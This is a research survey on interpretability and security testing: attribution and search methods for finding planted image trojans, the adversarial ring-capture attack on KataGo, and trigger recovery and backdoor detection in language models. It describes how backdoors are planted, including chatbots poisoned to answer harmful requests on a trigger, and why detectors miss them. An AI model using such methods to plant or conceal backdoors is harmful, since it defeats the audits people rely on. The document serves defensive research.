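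Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, come closest to settling the description before the test. Their agent, a language model with tools for generating and editing images, experiments on a classifier and writes down what the classifier seems to rely on. A separate language model turns this description into prompts for two new sets of images of the object, one with the described attribute and one without. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too close, the agent revises the description and tries again. In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", then found that the highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bears.

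The agent found that CLIP, a widely used image model, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues also tested the agent on classifiers they built to depend on known attributes. It identified both attributes in 80% of cases when a classifier needed the two together, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's biases limit which hypotheses it generates.

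## Finding planted flaws in an image classifier with attribution and with search

In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier to give wrong labels whenever certain triggers were present, then compared attribution and search by testing whether each could reveal the triggers. Such planted links between trigger and label are called trojans or backdoors. Because the researchers had chosen each trigger and knew that it caused the wrong label, they could mark any answer right or wrong.

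### Twelve trojans of three types

Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that could already recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They altered a small fraction of the images or labels in the ImageNet training set, then trained the model on it for two more passes. They picked the wrong labels at random, so a trigger had no natural connection to its label.

| Type | Triggers, with the wrong label in brackets | How often the trigger worked |
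|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star on a wallet (orangutan), strawberry on a red wolf (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar (vizsla), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans on a piggy bank (ruler), wood grain on a ladle (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (mobile phone), doughnut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 images. They blurred its edges so that the network could not just learn to detect a pasted square. For a style trojan, they redrew the whole image in a texture such as elephant skin. Natural-feature trojans required no change to any image. In one case, a separate detector found photographs that already contained a fork, and the researchers relabelled them "cicada". They consider these trojans the most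 realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in the same way.

Four of the trojans each work on only one class of object. The green star, for example, works only on wallets. To train the network to respond to the combination of star and wallet, the researchers also added the star to images of other things without changing their labels. The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points.

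### How integrated gradients divides the credit

The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, including integrated gradients. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, this method gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

The integral is the average rate at which the output changes with feature i along the straight line from the baseline to x. The method multiplies this average by the total change in the feature along that line.

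Sundararajan and colleagues consider F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Every point on the straight line from baseline to input has the form (α, 3α), so the minimum is always x₁. The average gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which gives scores of 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, raises one variable at a time and averages over the possible orders. If x₁ rises first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ rises too, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order x₁ gets all the credit, so each variable scores ½ on average. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

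A search starting from (1, 3) would look for changes that affect the output. Changing x₂ alone has no effect if each variable can change by at most 1, but lowering it alone by more than 2 lowers the output. Integrated gradients correctly gives x₂ zero for the straight line from the baseline, but that doesn't mean x₂ has no influence.

Supporters of integrated gradients often justify it with axioms, such as the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews these arguments and notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, which uses a straight-line path, but that each argument fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice still rests on assumptions.

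### Attribution with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues tested attribution methods only on patch trojans, and gave every method images that contained the trigger. For each image, they made a mask with 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, then measured the correlation between the mask and the attribution map. They used 100 images and two networks. For comparison, they ran a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network.

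Most of the 16 methods did no better than the edge detector on average. Five did modestly better, and only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and runs the network again to see how much the output changes. Casper and colleagues warn that this success may not extend to other flaws, since occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

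The mask shows where the trigger is, but not which of its pixels the network uses. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, an accurate map would mark only those and correlate poorly with the mask. *What Do You See?* (2020), an earlier test of seven attribution methods on 36 trojaned classifiers, also measured overlap with the trigger and so has the same weakness. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, replace the pixels the map highlights in a triggered image with pixels from the clean version. If the map is good, this should undo the trigger's effect. They prefer this to deleting the highlighted pixels, because deletion produces images unlike any the network has seen. They also prefer it to retraining the network on such images, because retraining changes the network under study.

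### Search without the trigger

The nine search methods received no images containing a trigger. Each built 100 images meant to produce the wrong label, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten best-scoring images from each method. They showed these to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

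Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation, which builds an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The neuron was either the output neuron for the wrong label or one of the ten inner neurons that contribute most to it. The image was either a sum of waves or the output of a small network that computes each pixel's colour. A fifth method, TABOR, is a security tool for reconstructing small triggers. The other four were ordinary adversarial patches, two kinds of patch made with an image generator, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images that act like those patches.

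The table groups the results by type of trojan. Each figure is the average share of people who chose the right trigger.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Output neuron, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Output neuron, small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
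| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator patch, latents adjusted | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator patch, generator retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No method reached an overall identification rate of 50%. People who saw the images from all nine methods did slightly better than those who saw images from the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between trojans. With the retrained generator, 1% of people identified the fork and 100% identified the sandwich, but 98% identified the fork when the latents were adjusted instead. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together.

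Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the output neuron. The researchers suspect that the network detects a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons mostly show features with little relevance to the trigger.

The three best methods did much better on natural-feature trojans than on patches, even though the natural triggers worked less often. This may be partly because people in the survey chose from words for the natural features and from pictures for the other types.

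No method revealed the style trojans. TABOR's 27% is twice the rate of guessing, but its images look essentially like noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who have to choose will pick the option the noise most resembles, and that this is sometimes the right one. Even a high score on the other trojans doesn't show that people could have named the trigger without a list.

Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's candidate images in a separate test, its top ten included the right trigger for only two of the four trojans.

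### What the two tests have in common

Casper and colleagues conclude that the search methods "do more with less", since they had some success without any images of the trigger. But the two tests have no common scale. One compares maps with masks for four patch trojans, and the other counts people's answers for all twelve. Nobody asked people to name a trigger from an attribution map, which would be a poor test anyway because anyone can see a smiley pasted on a photograph. The results show that most attribution maps locate a known trigger badly and that search can sometimes reveal an unknown one, but not that search would be better at locating a trigger in a given image.

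Planted flaws may also be much easier to find than real ones, as Casper and colleagues accept. Trojan training tends to create a very strong link between trigger and label. The patch triggers worked more than 90% of the time, but most of the natural patches that SNAFUE found for an ordinary classifier were unreliable. Casper and colleagues caution that a tool could fail their test and still be useful, because the test covers only twelve trojans and one kind of question.

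### The 2024 competition

The 49% became the score to beat in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition, announced in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, offered $4,000 for the best new method and $1,000 for finding each of four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

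A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator that also looked for differences between the predictions of the trojaned network and a clean one. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks FEUD second. This method optimises a patch, has an image-and-text model describe it, and redraws it with a diffusion model.

Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, came third without generating any images. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then uses the gradient to measure how much moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. Comparing the results with those from a clean network gives a list of words to which the trojaned network is unusually sensitive.

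The secret triggers were a spoon (lawn mower), a carrot (drum), a chair (coho salmon) and a potted plant (punching bag). Yun's team and Nicolson identified all four, two other teams found three each, and an entrant who used SNAFUE found only the spoon. That entrant's guesses included "barrel" for drum and "boxing gloves" for punching bag. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so the network may have learned these associations from ordinary photographs. Both guesses counted as wrong because neither was a planted trigger. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who generated typical images of each class, also found that strong natural features tended to obscure the trojans.

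Both entries that found all four secret trojans relied on a clean network for comparison. Someone investigating a natural flaw has no such network. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably share any flaw that comes from the data, so the comparison would hide it. TextCAVs shows that finding an unknown trigger doesn't always require a search over inputs, though it can only find triggers on its list of words.

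Nobody found the style trojans. The report suggests that current tools can't interpret them, or that they are too hard for untrained people to recognise. In a later SaTML competition, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), entrants had to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

### Other tests of attribution

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used adversarial search against attribution itself. For an image x, they looked for the change δ that maximises

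D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

where I is the attribution map and D measures the difference between two maps. The change had to stay within a perturbation budget and leave the predicted label the same. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the label remained "trailer truck". Across 512 ImageNet photographs, even random changes of 8 to every pixel value left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in common. The search had a much larger effect. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

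A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular image. Two nearly identical images can have different maps that are both correct, because the network's sensitivity differs between them. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps are wrong, but their result is a reason not to assume that a map for one image also applies to similar images.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network's training. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, hardly changed, so they can't explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

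The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they kept the sign of each score, the ranking of the pixels was soon unrelated to the original. But the map still visibly showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. The formula helps explain this because it multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. People can therefore find a map convincing because it looks like the photograph.

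Researchers still use this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps from a new kind of image classifier, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method. Suppose someone uses only a feature's score to judge whether changing that feature near the given input would affect the output. For any reasonably flexible class of models, this is no better than guessing in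 the worst case, because the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect is no higher than the worst-case chance of a false alarm.

Two models with one feature each show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises at a rate of 2 until x = 0.75, then falls at the same rate. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets a score of 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.8. The score depends on the total change in output from the baseline to the input, not on the slope at the input.

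The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features that hardly mattered. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The plain gradient provably gives the right answer for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Occlusion does a simple version of this, which may be why it did best on the planted patches.

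*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, so a faithful one would differ between the two models and therefore be unstable. Adversarial search faces a similar problem when an input found on one network fails on its retrained copies.

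Even with these results, it is still useful to ask which part of a given image caused the network's output, as attribution methods try to do. A search may reveal that forks can make the trojaned network output "cicada", but the fork trigger worked on only 31% of test images. If the network labels a photograph of a dinner table "cicada", the search doesn't show whether the fork or something else on the table was responsible. To find out, someone has to cover the fork and run the network again.

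## The weakness found in superhuman Go programs

Casper and colleagues knew what was wrong with their classifier because they had planted the flaws. In 2022, a search found a serious flaw that nobody had planted in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo plays far better than any person and had accurate information about the board, but it made a strategic mistake because it could not recognize when a certain shape of stones was in danger.

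### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

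KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It learned by playing against itself. Before each move, the program looks ahead through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that 128 visits per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

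### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Earlier adversarial policies had beaten simulated robots that performed below human level, so it was possible that only weak players were vulnerable. Wang and colleagues looked for the policy π that maximises

P(π beats V),

where V is a frozen copy of KataGo with a set number of visits. The adversary can make only legal moves, and KataGo chooses all its own moves, so it has to help build every position in which it loses.

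The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position but not see the weights. An adversary that always loses learns slowly, so they first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved on to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

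The first adversary exploited a scoring convention. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. KataGo trained under computer rules that leave most such stones on the board. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area, which stopped that area from counting. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost.

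Getting KataGo to pass too early worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, but it stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Passing was a real error under the rules KataGo had trained with, but the error concerned when to stop playing, and KataGo had usually won by human scoring. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

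### Capturing a ring of stones

They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as it took to train KataGo. It found a different attack, which also worked on the unpatched version.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
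| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

In one typical game, the adversary placed a small group at move 20 that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In such games, KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

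More look-ahead helps KataGo because it can then detect the capture in advance. But as the adversary trained against more look-ahead, it learned to set traps that took longer to close. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, each from the last point where KataGo could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

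The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about beginner level.

### People who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without help from a computer. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each program set to 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

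A post on the forum LessWrong, first titled *Go has been un-solved* and later *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives simple instructions for the attack. The player lets the program surround a small group, then starts filling the liberties of the surrounding stones, even if a normal count suggests that the player will lose the race.

The trained adversary itself transferred much less well. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A beginner should win none, so even these few wins suggest a shared weakness. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its opponent's, whereas Pelrine could adapt. His results are the best evidence that the researchers described the flaw correctly, because a person who knew only the general idea would have failed if the adversary had depended on some exact pattern of stones that nobody had noticed.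 They don't show why the network misjudges rings, since a player can win this way without knowing the reason.

### What inspection of the network added

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each step a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. Wu suggests the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circle repeatedly and include the same liberties more than once. Suppose a ring of 12 stones has three liberties and the totals move one stone per step. After 36 steps they would have gone round three times, and the network would count nine liberties.

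Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even if the inner group was still trapped. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for the network to learn a more complex method that handles them. He was more than 70% confident in his general explanation.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error in the network's activations. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. Only one position in each pair had a complete ring, but both had the same best moves and the same player in the lead. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one activation for each point on the board) differed across the whole board between the two positions. These channels did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken. The same channels also differed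 between this version of KataGo and a later one that had trained on ring positions.

This shows where the network responds to a complete ring, but not how it counts. The later version began to diverge from the earlier one several layers before layer 26, so these channels may reflect the error without causing it. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. It is well established that the ring causes the misjudgement, but the double counting is still a conjecture. The comparison also depended on the adversarial search, because ordinary games would have provided almost no rings to compare.

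### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used even a little look-ahead. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

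In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information between distant parts of the board in a single layer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, and all four adversaries in the table won by capturing rings.

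| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 27% |
| The same with positions from newer attacks, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two figures come from different adversaries, so they don't show that the extra positions made KataGo worse. Those positions did stop the attacks they came from, cutting one adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%.

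The new attacks varied the size and place of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see them all as the same problem, solved by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. The defended programs evidently learned something narrower. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

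Some of the repetition may come from the method, because most of the new adversaries started from one that already attacked rings. But the adversary that won 81% started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it still ended up capturing rings.

Another adversary with the same starting point found a different flaw. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented this, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. The network made this mistake even though it receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Further look-ahead mostly prevents the error, and after Wu added such positions to the training, this adversary won none of 200 games.

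Pelrine tried to reproduce several of the new attacks by hand. He beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and needed three attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits with an unusually large ring. Another ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he won by making a move that also threatened something else. The trained adversary doesn't seem to do that, so he may not have found what makes its attack work. He managed the two-stone attack only when KataGo was limited to a single visit.

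The transformer result changes Wu's explanation, because the transformer had the same weakness without any convolutions. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. A transformer could still learn to count by passing totals along, so double counting remains possible. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program rarely meets positions it would not create itself. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, also raises the possibility that something in the game itself is responsible.

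### What playing strength had not revealed

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. KataGo's results against strong opponents could not reveal the problem, because strong opponents seldom create large rings that are in danger.

Ratings also assume that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every amateur who plays normally, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single number for each player can represent these results.

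Further ordinary training did not help either. Tseng and colleagues tested the original adversary against successive versions of their transformer and of a small convolutional program. Both programs lost to the adversary more often as they became stronger.

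## Planted triggers in language models, and what search and probes recover

Researchers who plant triggers in a language model can compare them with the text a search finds, as they did with the image trojans. They could not do this with KataGo's weakness, which was accidental. Searches easily find text that sets off a planted behaviour, but that text is rarely the original trigger.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

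*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses a competition that made this comparison on a large scale. The organisers trained Pythia, an open language model, to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten triggers, so one model contained 1,000 trojans. Entrants received the weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 without changing the weights, using at most two days on a high-end graphics processor.

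The scoring used BLEU, a measure of how closely one text matches another. BLEU combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in one text that also occur in the other, and penalises texts that are too short. Suppose the planted trigger is "describe the old harbour at dawn" and the guess is "describe the old harbour in winter". Four of the guess's six words match, along with three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The score is the fourth root of the product of these shares, (4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) = 0.51.

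The organisers ranked entries by the average of two measures. The reverse-engineered attack success rate is the average BLEU score between the target and the text that the model produces from a submitted trigger. Recall compares the triggers themselves:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [highest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted triggers x].

The table gives results for the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights. ARCA is a search that optimises the prompt and the output together.

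| Method | Produces the target | Resembles the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (the 2019 token search) | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, standard version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's triggers almost always produced the target, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. The two scores also did not rise together. ARCA produced the target far more often than the 2019 search, but its triggers were less like the planted ones. Most entrants eventually produced the target close to 100% of the time, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could find working triggers.

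In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attributes the gap to the number of possible triggers. By a rough calculation, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If one string in 10³⁰ produced a given target, 10¹⁷ strings would work, and only ten of them would be planted. A search that stops at the first working string would almost never stop at a planted one, unless planting made those ten easier to find.

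The planted triggers did not stand out much from other strings. When entrants started a search from a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found nearby strings that did better. The organisers planted the triggers more firmly in the final models, which made improvements harder to find but did not rule them out. Entrants also tried several other scoring functions, and none singled out the planted triggers. A real auditor would have even less information, since nobody would supply the target texts, sample triggers or the original model.

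### What an unintended trigger says about the model

An unintended trigger is a security problem because it makes the model produce the target, but it may reveal nothing about the planted link. Rakotonirina and colleagues' nonsense prompts, for example, worked on a version of Pythia with no trojans. A useful control would be to run the same search on the model as it was before the organisers planted the trojans. If the search finds triggers just as quickly in that model, the planting did not help the search.

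One result from the competition suggests that the planting did matter. A team found that searching for one target's trigger was much faster when they started from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing visible in common. The team kept pools of working triggers and started new searches from them. Training on 1,000 trojans may have made the model more likely in general to respond to an odd prompt with one of the targets. If so, the unintended triggers show an effect of the planting that can't be seen from the list of planted triggers.

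A model with a planted trigger may also respond to similar triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two chatbots to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each method of planting, they made ten alternative triggers using simple rules for splitting words by syllable or number of characters, and found that these could also produce harmful answers. With one method, the trigger worked on 70% of requests to Llama 2 when placed at the start, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. With another, the rate fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end, contrary to their conclusion that position hardly matters. Each rate comes from 50 requests. Training on harmful answers can also weaken refusals generally, so these rates need comparing with the rate for the same requests without any trigger.

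If the result holds, recall is partly the wrong measure for someone who wants to understand the model, because it measures whether a search recovers the exact string planted in the training data. A search that found another string in the family would score poorly, even though the model responds to that string in the same way.

### A small case where search recovers the phrase

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, argue that earlier papers on reconstructing triggers had not shown that their methods find the true triggers. They planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." as a trigger in five copies of a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When the phrase was added to negative reviews, the models labelled at least 98% of them positive.

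Their search gives each candidate phrase z the score

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z),

and looks for the lowest. M is the average margin by which the model still prefers the correct label after someone adds z to a negative review. K measures how similar the model's activations for z are to its activations for ordinary positive reviews, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty steers the search away from words such as "magnificent", much as the 2019 search excluded opinion words. The search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, extends each by one more token and repeats this up to a length of three.

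"Seriously" was among the five best single tokens for all five poisoned models. The researchers list three-token results for two of the models. The full trigger phrase ranked first for one and second for the other, behind "Overall some treat". For another model, the eight best two-token phrases all contained "seriously". An auditor who saw only the top phrase might be misled, but a word that recurs throughout the list is a good clue to what the model relies on.

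The conditions were favourable because the model had only two possible answers and the researchers limited the search to three tokens, the length of the planted phrase without its full stop. They leave models that write free text to future work. The experiment shows that search can recover a planted trigger, but not that it could have done so in the 2023 challenge.

### TrojAI: detecting a trojan without recovering its trigger

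Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know whether it contains a trojan. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up the TrojAI programme to develop tests for trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the programme's final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

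The programme uses the term "trigger inversion" for searches that work back from a model to a trigger. A team led by Purdue University used such methods to score between 0.92 and 0.94 in five rounds on text models in 2021 and early 2022. In a 2024 round on large language models, two teams scored a perfect 1.00. These scores measure something different from the 2023 challenge results, which is why they can seem to contradict them. Several of the best methods never reconstruct the trigger.

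One of Purdue's methods, PICCOLO, estimates which words are likely to be in a trigger instead of trying to recover the exact phrase. It then tests whether the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes the presence of any of those words, and whether the final classifier relies on that encoding.

BAIT, the Purdue method that scored 1.00 on large language models, reconstructs the target text. Training a model on a planted target makes each token of the target strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model follows one of these tokens with the same text almost regardless of the prompt, that text is probably a planted target. In a test on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while five token searches adapted to look for the trigger and target at the same time averaged 0.61. The other method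 that scored 1.00 looks for text the model seems to have memorised.

BAIT needs a fixed target text, so it has nothing to reconstruct if the trigger changes only the model's tone or opinions. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

Other teams looked for trojans in the weights without running the model. One method trains a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and trojaned models. In a round on question answering it scored 0.97, close to the best other result of 0.99. In a round on object detection with varied architectures and datasets it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, while trigger inversion scored 0.93. Reading the weights is fast and works best on small models with known clean models for comparison. It is also easier when every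 model comes from one public source, since the analyst can subtract the source's weights. In large models, the trace of a trojan gets lost among the other weights. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computation and assumes a small, consistent trigger.

Trigger inversion often gives an auditor an input to examine, which a detector that reads only weights does not. Even an inexact trigger can be useful. In one TrojAI project, researchers used reconstructed triggers to remove trojans from text models, and the success rate of the planted triggers fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. But a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The programme found that untampered models often have exploitable weaknesses, learned from accidental patterns in the training data.

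### Sampling what the model memorised

A model that has memorised its poisoned training examples might repeat them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a scanner based on this idea. The scanner samples text from the model and uses the model's output probabilities and attention patterns to pick out likely triggers. Unlike an optimised string, a memorised example could contain the planted trigger itself. The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes, but it fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned data.

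Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the sampling step on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each with no prompt. Only one was related to the planted behaviour, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered that behaviour.

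This was a hard case for the method because the trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the training data contained no single phrase for the model to memorise. The result is a reason to doubt that sampling will reveal triggers of this kind, but it is only weak evidence about whether sampling will reveal fixed strings, which the model would have seen word for word in many training examples.

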